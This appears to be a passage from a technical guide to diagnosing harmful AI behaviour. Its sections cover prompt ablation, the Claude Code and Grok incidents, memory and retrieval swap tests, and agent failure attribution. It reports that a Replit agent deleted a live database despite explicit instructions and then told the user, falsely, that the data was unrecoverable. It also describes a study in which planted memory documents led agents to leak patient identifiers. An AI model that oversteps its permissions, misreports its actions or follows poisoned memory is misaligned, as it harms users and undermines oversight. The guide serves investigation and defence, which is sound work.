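Testing a pinned model is also not equivalent to testing a consumer product. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website and through the developer interface, under a name that OpenAI offered for evaluating the ChatGPT model. The developer version showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, and the website version referred users to outside help 40 times as often. The researchers can't say which part of ChatGPT caused the difference. An investigator who tests the developer version to find out what ChatGPT told somebody could blame the model for behaviour that the product's other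 parts would have prevented. With GPT-5, the gap between the two versions was smaller and in the opposite direction.

### What retirement does to an investigation

When a provider retires a model version, customers can no longer compare it with other versions. The clinic's two-by-two table needed both models. Without the old one, the clinic can still measure 2 harmful replies per 1,000 with the old prompt and 20 with the new one, both on the new model. It can show that the prompt matters, but not that the new model made anything worse. That becomes a serious problem if the provider denies that it did, or answers a lawsuit by saying that it has discontinued the version in question.

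A retired model's name can keep working after the provider has replaced the model behind it. In January 2026 Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many weights. Chauvin and colleagues detected this as one of their eight changes, and Together AI's public changelog confirmed it. An engineer who replayed an old incident under the old name in February would have received fluent replies and no error message. If the replies were harmless, she might have concluded that the original model was not at fault. Before trusting any replay, she should check the changelog and the model name returned with each reply, and compare a few probe answers with ones saved at the time of the incident.

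When the provider announces that it will retire a version, the clinic's engineers should rerun every unresolved incident on that version before it shuts down, along with the standard medical questions. They should save the replies, with token probabilities if the provider offers them. They can also ask the provider to keep the weights. If the model is open-weight, they can download a copy and run it themselves for as long as the inquiry lasts, but this won't reproduce a fault in the provider's serving software.

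## Testing the system prompt and product settings

The clinic can test its own system prompt and settings more easily than the provider's weights, because it keeps every revision and can restore any of them. Its engineers should first list every change to the prompt, temperature, reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before it replies) and other settings, with the time each went live, and compare those times with the first harmful reply in the logs. Changes made after that reply didn't start the problem, so the possible causes are the earlier changes and anything else that changed in the same week.

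Next they replay the week's inputs with the old prompt and hold everything else fixed. With the new model, restoring revision 30 cuts the clinic's rate from 20 harmful replies per 1,000 to 2, so something that changed between the revisions matters. To find it, the engineers run an ablation, which usually means removing one line at a time and measuring the rate again. Here the trouble came from a deleted line, so they need to undo each edit, whether it added words or cut them. They undo the edits one at a time, then in pairs. If the revisions differ by six edits, that makes 6 single tests and 15 pairs, or 22 versions with the full new prompt. Each version needs about 520 replies to tell 20 per 1,000 from 2, for a total of about 11,400. Finally, they repeat the ablation on every model that uses the prompt.

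Engineers should compare the whole assembled input, because the file called "system prompt" may hold only part of the instructions. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) ran 1,886 releases of five programming assistants and intercepted the first request each release sent to its model. In one request from Claude Code, the sentence the user had typed made up 0.03% of the text. Most of the rest was instructions and tool descriptions, and for three of the five assistants, tool descriptions took up most of the request from the latest release. The collection includes 493 Claude Code releases from 18 months, nearly one a day. For the four assistants with public source code, the researchers found a directly stated reason for only 48% of the changes to the request text that they examined.

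### Removing lines singly and together

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) contains a small ablation. In a word problem, the model had to calculate how long people would take to assemble a puzzle from its size and their speed, convert the time to different units, and report a smaller number than it had calculated. It answered 1 in all five runs. Removing the unit conversion changed all five answers. Removing the size and speeds changed only one, because the model guessed a small number of hours anyway. Removing the instruction to report a smaller number changed none.

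This last instruction can affect the answer, even though it may appear to do nothing. In the runs without the unit conversion, four answers were 60 and the fifth was 30, because in that run the model followed the instruction to report less. One line's effect may not show until another line is removed, so the engineers need to test pairs. Five runs are also too few to show that a line has no effect. A line that changes 45% of answers will leave five in a row unchanged about one time in twenty.

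*Instruction Bleed* (2026) calculates that the 10,000 or more add-on instruction modules for one agent system, OpenClaw, form over 50 million pairs, and recommends testing a sample. Another option is a covering array, a test plan that covers every pair in a small number of configurations. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, used one on Claude Code's own prompt, which he divided into 56 blocks. He could remove 22 of them without breaking the tools or the security rules. On Claude Haiku 4.5, removing any of the 22 made the model follow its instructions less well overall. When he translated the prompt into Spanish, removing most of them made the model follow its instructions better.

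Mason also ran the full prompt on models from other companies. One block restricts the use of a to-do list tool while the assistant is saving code changes. In English, Claude Haiku scored 1.00 on following it and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 scored 0.00. The evidence is rough because Mason ran each test only three times, models graded some of their own replies, and the paper lists Gemini's score on the Mandarin version as 1.00 in one place and 0.00 in another. However, two other papers also found that the same text can affect models differently. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), the same added text raised compliance by 5.8 points on Google's Gemma and made no significant difference on two other models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that a prompt tuned for one model mostly left other models' accuracy unchanged or lowered it. An ablation result on one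 model therefore may not hold for another.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic had to use this procedure on Claude Code after users complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | When it was live | Who encountered it | What they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Less intelligent answers |
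| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The second change was meant to save money and time. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history for use on later turns. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the input, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache had already expired after an hour's pause, so Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once when the user came back. A bug instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Claude kept editing files without the reasoning that had led to the edits. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which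 Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

Together the changes looked like a broad but inconsistent decline in quality, because each reached different people on a different schedule. Programmers who had set the effort to high by hand were not affected by the first change, and those who began a new session for every task were not affected by the second. The complaints fitted no single date, and at first Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. None of the three changes was live between 10 and 16 April, so they cannot explain complaints about those days. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports a possible explanation that is not in Anthropic's account: users on Reddit said that Claude Code was handing more subtasks than they expected to the cheaper Haiku model, which they could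 see only in detailed logs.

Anthropic says it could confirm immediately that its API, the interface developers use to call its models directly, was unaffected. Outsiders can run a similar check by sending the same tasks to the same model through both the API and the product. If only the product's answers get worse, the cause is probably in the prompt, the settings or the scaffolding.

The three changes reached users despite Anthropic's tests, for different reasons. The tests showed that the lower effort setting slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. Anthropic accepted that trade and told users about it in the product, but users disagreed. The caching fault passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which a test is unlikely to include. Anthropic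 calls this a corner case, but Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the account and estimates that he spends more time in them than in new ones.

Two unrelated experiments also hid the caching fault. One was an internal test of message queuing on Anthropic's servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tried the public version didn't see it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. An investigator who can't reproduce a fault should list every experiment running on the test machines and switch them off one by one.

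Under the length limit, the model had to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final replies to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the model normally solves 80% of the tasks in a test and the drop is three percentage points, detecting it takes about 2,900 runs per version by the usual formula. Averaging over many kinds of task would dilute the drop further. *CASPER* (2026) cites earlier work that, for this reason, recommends that engineers look for regressions in groups of similar cases.

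A drop on one evaluation out of many can also be luck. If Anthropic ran 20 evaluations (it doesn't give the number), each with a 5% chance of showing a false drop, at least one would show a false drop on a given model 64% of the time. The same evaluation would show one on both models only about 5% of the time, so the drop on the second model makes the result fairly convincing. Testing Opus 4.6 also helps separate the effect of the prompt from that of the new model, because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and the length limit on the same day. People had used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code for weeks without the limit, but nobody had used Opus 4.7 there without it until 20 April.

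Anthropic adds that the limit caused the damage "in combination with other prompt changes", which it doesn't name. InfoQ mentions a user who still found instructions to be "short and concise" in the prompt after Anthropic had announced the reversal. That phrase isn't part of the limit Anthropic withdrew, so both accounts may be right. Anyone can check the prompt by intercepting the request, as Paixão and colleagues did. Anthropic now promises to test every prompt change on each model and to apply instructions written for one model only to that model.

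### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in replies to users' unrelated posts on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and received them along with a discussion of attacks on white farmers. Before xAI gave an explanation, Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, inferred from the replies that someone had changed the system prompt. He argued that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make.

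It was reasonable to infer that the prompt was at fault, but other causes were possible. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also suspected the prompt, but he said that badly done extra training could make a model apply a new pattern everywhere. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic made a version of Claude mention the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, xAI then blamed "an unauthorized modification" of the prompt, made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The company promised that nobody could modify Grok's prompts without review, and it began publishing them.

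### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Over the next few days the public heard several explanations.

| When | Who | Explanation | Part it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Users | Newly published instructions told Grok to assume that some media information is biased | System prompt |
| After the posts | X | The company would block hate speech before Grok posted it, and update the model "where training could be improved" | Filters and training |
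| 9 July | Elon Musk, xAI's owner | Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | Users, and a model too eager to please them |
| Late on 11 July | xAI | An update to the surrounding code had added old instructions to Grok's input | Scaffolding |

Musk's explanation can't be complete, because Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the posts came without any such request from a user. According to xAI, an update to code "upstream" of Grok added a set of disused instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X. The review that xAI had promised in May may not have covered this, since by its account nobody had deliberately edited the prompt. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked which checks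 the company had actually introduced.

xAI says it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, the lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler. After deleting the old instructions, xAI replayed the threads that had set Grok off and reported that the problem was gone.

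This is the right procedure, but xAI published no failure rates, number of runs or results for combinations. *Groks instructies*, a private page that reproduces xAI's full statement, lists eleven added instructions, which make 55 pairs and 165 groups of three to test. xAI doesn't say whether each of the three lines it identified was enough to cause harm or whether it took all three. Grok's published prompt had also recently gained a line telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. xAI deleted that line after the incident, so an outside ablation should include it as a twelfth possible cause.

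The published prompt line probably wasn't enough to cause Grok's posts by itself. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI's revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they had empirical support, so if such a line were enough, the posts should have returned. But X had meanwhile said it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted it, so a filter could have hidden a recurrence.

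### Whether the model was involved

xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". As a description of what changed that night, the phrase may well be accurate. xAI says that no other service using its models was affected, which is what one would expect if the weights were unchanged and the trigger lay in the code for X. But a system prompt affects a reply only through the model that reads it. The added lines asked Grok to match the tone of a thread, and training strongly influences whether a model matches a hateful one or refuses.

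Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt, particularly one that doesn't explicitly tell the model not to say what Nazis would say. He was speaking about the published line, before xAI revealed the old instructions, so he was considering the wrong text. His broader argument, that he would expect a developer to prevent hateful replies mainly through training and filters, still applies. In another case that July, xAI treated the prompt and the model as joint causes. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI patched the prompt and said a fix to the model was coming.

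A swap test would show whether the model contributed. The tester would rerun the threads that triggered Grok's hateful replies, with and without the eleven lines, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed and the output filters off. The test would cover the Grok version that was live on 8 July, the version from before its 4 July update, and several models from other companies. If all of them produced hateful replies at similar rates with the lines present, xAI's phrase would be fair. If the other companies' models stayed harmless, Grok's training would be a contributing cause. If only the newer Grok produced hateful replies, the update would be the next thing to investigate.

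Nobody appears to have published this test, although outsiders could do much of it cheaply. Mason's whole study took 19,118 calls and cost $69. Outsiders lack the Grok weights of that week and some of the threads, since X deleted many of Grok's posts. The two nearest experiments each cover a different part of the question:

- Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment* reports that CNN asked three chatbots to take on that tone. Grok 4 complied and produced antisemitic text, while Gemini and ChatGPT refused. The request came from the user, however, and each chatbot kept its own company's prompt and filters, so CNN compared whole products.
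- The New York Times changed the prompt and kept to Grok. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains that reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the prompts that xAI had published at different dates. By 11 July the prompts had moved more than half of the answers to the right, though FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third had moved to the left. Prompts clearly change what Grok says, but not always in the intended direction.

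This and the evidence that the same prompt line can have opposite effects on two models make it likely that Grok's training contributed to the July posts, though nobody has measured how much.

### Published prompts as evidence

The New York Times could run its test only because xAI had published its old prompts. Publishing prompts can also speed up repairs. In February 2025 users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and Fortune (2025) quoted xAI's Igor Babuschkin as saying the company had removed it as soon as people pointed it out.

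Grok's published prompt was misleading in July. On the morning of 8 July, Fortune reported that users were blaming the newly published instructions for Grok's shift to the right. But the lines that xAI later named as the cause of the hateful posts were not in the published prompt, because old code added them before the input reached the model. The log of assembled inputs records what a company sent to the model, which can differ from the published prompt it meant to send.

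Developers may also publish incomplete information about their prompts. Willison relays a user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to reveal its prompt. When xAI published the code and prompt of its programming assistant, Grok Build, in 2026, Willison found a single entry in the public history, so readers could not compare the prompt with an earlier version. Google publishes the code of Gemini CLI, its programming assistant, but *Arbiter* (2026) explains that the program assembles its prompt at run time from parts that settings turn on and off, so the source code doesn't show which parts a particular user got.

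For a program that runs on the user's own computer, an investigator can install the release from the week of the incident and capture the request it sends. Paixão and colleagues' method records only the first request of a session, so it misses instructions that the program loads later. It also fails for a chatbot on a website, because the company's servers assemble the input and outsiders never see it. In that case, an investigator has to ask the company for its logs.

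## Testing retrieval, memory, tools and agent steps

The assembled input also contains text that the deployer didn't write, such as retrieved passages, stored memories and tool results. This text differs between patients, so the clinic can't test it by restoring an old file, as it did with the system prompt. Its engineers have to start from the inputs of the patients who got bad answers and change one piece at a time.

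### Four questions about a retrieved passage

Suppose the assistant told a patient on lisinopril that ibuprofen was safe, although the pharmacy team has a current leaflet with the correct warning. The engineers work through four questions and stop at the first "no".

| Question | How to check | Who repairs it if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Was the passage in the index, the searchable copy of the library? | Look for a sentence from the leaflet in the saved index | Pharmacy team, by adding or replacing the leaflet |
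| Did the search retrieve it? | Run her question against the saved index and see where the passage ranks | Engineers, in the search |
| Did it reach the model? | Compare the retrieved passages with the assembled input | Engineers, in the code that trims the input |
| Did the model use it? | Swap passages and replay the input | Whoever controls the prompt or chooses the model |

The first three checks are look-ups that take minutes if the clinic saved the index. The search can miss a correct leaflet because the patient wrote "blood pressure tablets" and the leaflet calls them "ACE inhibitors". Or the indexing program may have split the leaflet so that the warning about ibuprofen is in one piece and the name of her medicine is in another. After repairing the first fault, the engineers should repeat the remaining checks, because they can't tell whether the model would have followed a leaflet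 that was missing from the index.

The fourth question needs two swap tests. In one, the engineers replace the retrieved passages with the correct one. In the other, they remove all the passages. Here are three imaginary clinics with the same problem, measured in harmful replies per 1,000:

| Clinic | Passages as logged | Correct passage only | No passages | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
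| A | 20 | 1 | 3 | A bad passage misleads the model |
| B | 20 | 1 | 20 | The right passage is missing, and the model answers anyway |
| C | 20 | 19 | 20 | The model makes little use of the passages |

Clinic A would do better without retrieval until somebody removes the bad leaflet. Improving the search would not help Clinic C. Clinic B's failure has two causes. Supplying the leaflet would prevent most of the harm, and so would an instruction to refer the patient to a pharmacist whenever the search finds nothing relevant. If B's specification already requires that referral, the model or the prompt is at fault even though the search also failed.

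The engineers should put the correct passage where the scaffolding would have put it, in the same format. A passage pasted at the end of the input, just after the patient's question, may influence the model more than it would in normal use. The engineers should also test with both the correct leaflet and the old one in the input, since staff often upload a new leaflet without deleting the old one.

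Automated tools for this diagnosis exist, but the evidence suggests that they need access to the agent's documents as well as the log. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that searches an agent's records for signs of a dissatisfied user, such as a correction, and identifies the document, prompt or tool description responsible. When deciding whether a document was missing or out of date, the system was right 33% of the time from the log alone, which is worse than chance if those were the only two options. When it could open the documents, it was right 83% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 96%). The test used 60 synthetic conversations with known faults because the company's real ones are confidential. The system found the faulty step in 72.7% of the test conversations.

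In *LLMRCA*, Tan, He and colleagues train a network on the logs, measurements and traces of normal requests. When something goes wrong, they look for the component whose records the network reconstructs worst. For faults in the quality of replies, the component it ranked first was the actual cause 92.86% of the time when all requests were of one type. They tested this on a single retrieval application that they set up themselves. Because the method learns what is normal, it would also probably miss a leaflet that had been wrong since the assistant's first day.

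Engineers can run the same kind of swap on tool results. When the prescription look-up has timed out, they replace the result with the patient's real list of medicines and replay the input. If the harmful replies stop, the time-out contributed. They should then replay the input with an explicit error message, because some scaffolding passes on a failed look-up as an empty list, which the model can't distinguish from the result for a patient who takes no medicines. In that case the pharmacy service needs to be more reliable, and the clinic's code needs to report failed look-ups as errors.

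### When memory looks like a bad model

A bad memory entry can keep causing harm long after the conversation that created it, and the result may look like a defect in the model's weights when it appears in the log. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied this with three cooperating agents that share a document store. They added documents that read like company policy but led the agents to put prohibited customer or patient identifiers in their reports. They gave 64 of the resulting failures, each caused by a stored document, to three automated attribution methods.

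One method identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases. Another identified the memory in 32 cases and the model in the other 32, and the third gave an ambiguous answer every time. The abstract mentions only the first result. The test also used the methods outside their purpose, since they were designed to identify an agent and a step in a log, not a document uploaded weeks earlier.

Ahad and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which a company then concludes that its model is misaligned, meaning that training left it with the wrong aims, and retrains it. The violation stops but returns a reporting cycle later, because the document is still in the store and the retrained model receives it too. The company should instead have quarantined the document, taking it out of use and keeping a copy as evidence.

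They also present a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish the two causes. The proof holds for an auditor who examines only the model and its behaviour, but in 59 of their 65 cases, the agent's recorded reasoning cited the planted document as its authority. A person reading that reasoning would at least know which policy to check with the compliance office. In the other six cases, the reasoning didn't mention the document.

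Removing stored entries is the more reliable test. Ahad and colleagues remove one entry at a time, starting with those the system retrieves most often, and rerun the task several times after each removal. The first removal that ends the harm identifies the entry responsible. This worked in 21 of the 24 scenarios where the harm recurred on replay, and it flagged no entry in 14 harmless scenarios. In the three failures, one model kept including patient identifiers after the entry was gone, apparently because its earlier reports, also in the store, contained many of them. Removing single entries also fails when either of two entries is enough to cause the harm. *MemAudit* (2026) combines a removal test with a search for entries that look out of place, and produces a ranked list of suspect entries to remove.

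Memory can cause harm even when nobody has planted anything in it. Suppose a patient mentions that a doctor once let her take ibuprofen for a sprained ankle, before she started on lisinopril. The assistant stores this as "doctor approved ibuprofen" and months later treats the note as current medical advice. Every part worked roughly as designed, and the remark was harmless when she made it.

In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) recommend naming the exact point at which stored information changed its role. Here a remark about the past became a standing permission when the assistant summarised it. Calling the incident a "memory failure" would hide that point. They also separate permission to store something from permission to act on it, so the clinic could keep the note but bar the assistant from treating it as medical approval. Deleting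 the note may not be enough, since later summaries could have copied it. The engineers should search for those copies, remove them and replay the question.

### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees the result, and the step that looks wrong is often a consequence of an earlier one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of the step at fault. A step in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would succeed with that step's action corrected, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps following from the correction. When several steps qualify, the earliest is the decisive error step.

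Suppose the clinic has an agent answer questions about medicines using patients' records. At step 3 it searches by surname and opens the record of another woman with the same name, who takes no regular medicines. At step 6 a checking module that should compare dates of birth accepts the record. At step 9 the agent tells the patient that ibuprofen is safe. Correcting any of the three steps would have prevented the bad advice, so step 3, the earliest, is the one that meets the definition.

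*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would attribute the failure to step 6, because it looks for the point at which the failure became inevitable and treats an error as recoverable while a later component is still supposed to catch it. The choice between steps 3 and 6 affects the repair. Searching by patient number fixes step 3, while repairing the date-of-birth check also catches wrong records that arrive in other ways. The clinic should do both and state in its finding which definition it used.

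Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of failed runs, to test whether a language model can find the decisive step by itself. It holds 184 runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that need web searches, files or calculation. Three experts labelled the runs, taking 23 to 31 hours each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The researchers then compared three ways of showing the log to GPT-4o. The figures for this comparison are averages over the four settings they tested.

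| Method | What the model does | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Reads the whole log and names the agent and step | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | Reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | Picks the half of the log with the mistake, then halves again | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, therefore come from two different methods, and no method identifies the step much more often than guessing does. A model that reads the whole log at once is better at tracking which agent did what, but it loses track of the exact step in a long log. A model that reads step by step can stop too early, at a mistake that a later step would have corrected. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods identified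 the step close to 0% of the time.

Combining two of the methods worked better. The model first read the whole log to choose an agent, then checked only that agent's steps one at a time. On logs from the hand-built system, this raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step from 7.9% to 12.3%, but took nearly nine times as much computation as reading the whole log once. All three methods were more useful across many failures, correctly identifying which of that system's agents made decisive errors most often. A deployer with hundreds of failures can use such a count to decide which component to repair first, but the count can't show an investigator what caused one patient's injury.

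### What later work improved

The biggest gain came from more complete logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received, and Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to attribute reliably. They collected 220 new failures from three agent systems, with the complete input at every step. With the outputs alone, their best method for analyzing a finished log identified the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17%. Adding the inputs and the system's configuration raised these figures to 66% and 30%.

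With replay, the model names some candidate steps, then reruns the system from each to test its guess. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step to 33.3% but barely changed accuracy in identifying the responsible agent. The investigators in these tests had the correct answer to each task. Without it, replay identified the step 27.6% of the time. In one of the three systems, the method found 52% of the errors in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Early mistakes, such as a badly divided task, often cause no visible trouble until much later. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

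Replay needs a control, because agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose the engineers correct step 3, rerun the agent once and get good advice. The uncorrected agent might also succeed 30% of the time from the same point, perhaps because it sometimes asks for a date of birth, so one success doesn't show that the correction worked. If the corrected version succeeds 90% of the time, the correction raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. By the formula for comparing two rates, about seven runs of each version would be enough to detect a difference that large, though the formula is rough for so few runs.

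*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) replays a failed task many times and applies spectrum analysis, a software debugging technique that looks for actions common in failed runs and rare in successful ones. This is a good way to find possible causes, but an action can also be common in failed runs because it is a response to trouble. For example, an agent will apologise and start over mostly in runs that are already going badly.

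Graph methods link each step to the earlier outputs it depended on, so an investigator can trace an error back without reading every step in between. *FALAT* (2026) searches along these links, and *DCFA* (2026) extracts short chains of them. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead scores steps by how unusual they are, and states that the scores only identify candidates and do not establish responsibility.

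The instructions that some researchers give their models would also suit a human investigator. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), the model must reread the log and decide whether a later step fixed each suspected mistake and whether an unbroken chain of causes still connects that mistake to the failure, quoting the log for both answers. It may change its finding only to an earlier step, and only if an exact quotation supports the change. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) warns the model against choosing a later step just because the failure is easier to see there. In the clinic's case, this warning would stop an investigator from settling on step 9 just because the patient complained about it.

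### When several attributions are valid

All these accuracy figures are based on the assumption that each failure has one right answer, which *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes. Three experienced engineers independently read 289 logs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about what the agents should have done. For example, one engineer might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to write code.

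The researchers conclude that language models looked bad at this task because earlier benchmarks marked reasonable answers as wrong. They had each model analyse a log three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared that ranking with the engineers'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best single model scored 0.44 on logs from a hand-built system, against 0.13 for random ranking. On shorter logs from automatically built systems, it scored 0.79, against 0.31. The models clearly do better than random ranking, but a score of 0.44 is far from good enough for a court or a regulator to rely on. The scale gives partial credit, so these scores can't be compared with the accuracy figures above.

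The engineers' disagreement is also weaker evidence than it seems that there are many valid answers. They were reading logs and couldn't correct a step and rerun the agents. Replay might show that some of the steps only one of them marked were mistakes that made no difference. It can't settle what the correct action was, though, because if one engineer replaces a step with a web search and the other replaces it with better code, both runs may succeed. The finding should therefore state the replacement, for example "searching by patient number instead of surname at step 3 would have prevented the error in 9 runs out of 10". Engineers can agree on that even if they disagree about the ideal action.

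### Permissions

An agent can do only what its scaffolding lets it do, so harm from an agent's action usually has at least two causes, the model's choice and the scaffolding that allowed it. In July 2025 a programming agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying the product. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. By his account, Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his approval. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. When he asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had panicked. An investigator should give that explanation very little weight, as with any model's account of its own behaviour.

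The model chose the command, and the scaffolding let it reach live data. Under the but-for test both were causes, since either a different command or a narrower permission would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said that the company was separating development databases from live ones automatically. The possible fixes differ in what they would have prevented:

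| Fix | Effect on this deletion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger written instructions | Uncertain, because the agent already had instructions | Anything else the agent's access allows |
| A better-behaved model | Less likely, by an amount nobody has measured | Rare mistakes across many users |
| A separate development database | Prevented: the command would have destroyed a copy | Mistakes that staff later release to the live system |
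| Approval by a person, which the scaffolding enforces | Prevented, if the person read the request | People who approve everything |
| A tested backup | Not prevented, but quick to undo | Changes since the last backup |

The measures in the first two rows make the agent less likely to issue a destructive command, and those in the next two stop the command from taking effect. If agents attempt such a deletion once in 10,000 sessions and the company runs a million sessions a year, there will be about 100 attempts a year. A model that attempted it a tenth as often would still make about 10, while an agent without access to live data could not delete any of it.

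The model is still at fault, because an agent that ignores an explicit instruction to stop will cause trouble wherever nobody has thought to restrict it. Its developer should measure how often it does so. To do this safely, an investigator can restore a copy of the database, give the agent the permissions it had at the time, and replay the session many times from just before the deletion. Running the same replays with the narrower permissions shows whether the restriction works and whether the agent then looks for another way to reach the data.

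## Testing whether the users or their requests changed

Harmful replies can become more common even when no part of the clinic's assistant changes. Suppose the clinic starts printing a link to the assistant on its prescription labels. Patients who used to ask about opening hours now ask about their medicines, and the assistant has always handled those questions less well. Engineers call it distribution shift when a system's users or their requests differ from those it was tested with. An investigator who tests only the components will either find no cause or blame the one that changed most recently.

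### Separating the mix from the failure rate

Suppose the clinic sorts its conversations into everyday ones, such as booking an appointment, and ones about health, then measures how often each kind fails (the figures are invented).

| | Everyday: share | Everyday: failures | Health: share | Health: failures | Failures overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.19% |
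| June | 70% | 0.1% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.52% |

January's overall rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%. The same calculation gives 0.52% for June, a rise of 0.33 percentage points. Both the mix of conversations and the failure rate for health questions changed.

To estimate the effect of the changed mix, the engineers can combine June's mix with January's failure rates: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.37%. By this calculation, the mix added 0.18 percentage points and the higher health failure rate added the other 0.15. They could equally combine January's mix with June's failure rates, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.24%. Then the rate added 0.05 points and the mix added 0.28. The two answers differ because a higher failure rate for health questions adds more failures when more of the questions are about health.

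Depending on which change is counted first, a company could truthfully attribute 85% of the rise to the mix, or a claimant's lawyer could truthfully attribute nearly half of it to the system. A fair report gives all four rates (0.19, 0.37, 0.24 and 0.52), or says that 0.18 points came from the mix alone, 0.05 from the rate alone and 0.10 from the two together. A report with room for only one split should state the order. Counting the mix first is the useful order for deciding on repairs, because the clinic has June's patients now, and restoring January's health rate would lower its overall rate by 0.15 points.

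The overall failure rate can rise even while the assistant improves. If both failure rates had fallen by a fifth, to 0.08% and 0.8%, the overall rate with June's mix would still have been 0.30%, up from 0.19% in January.

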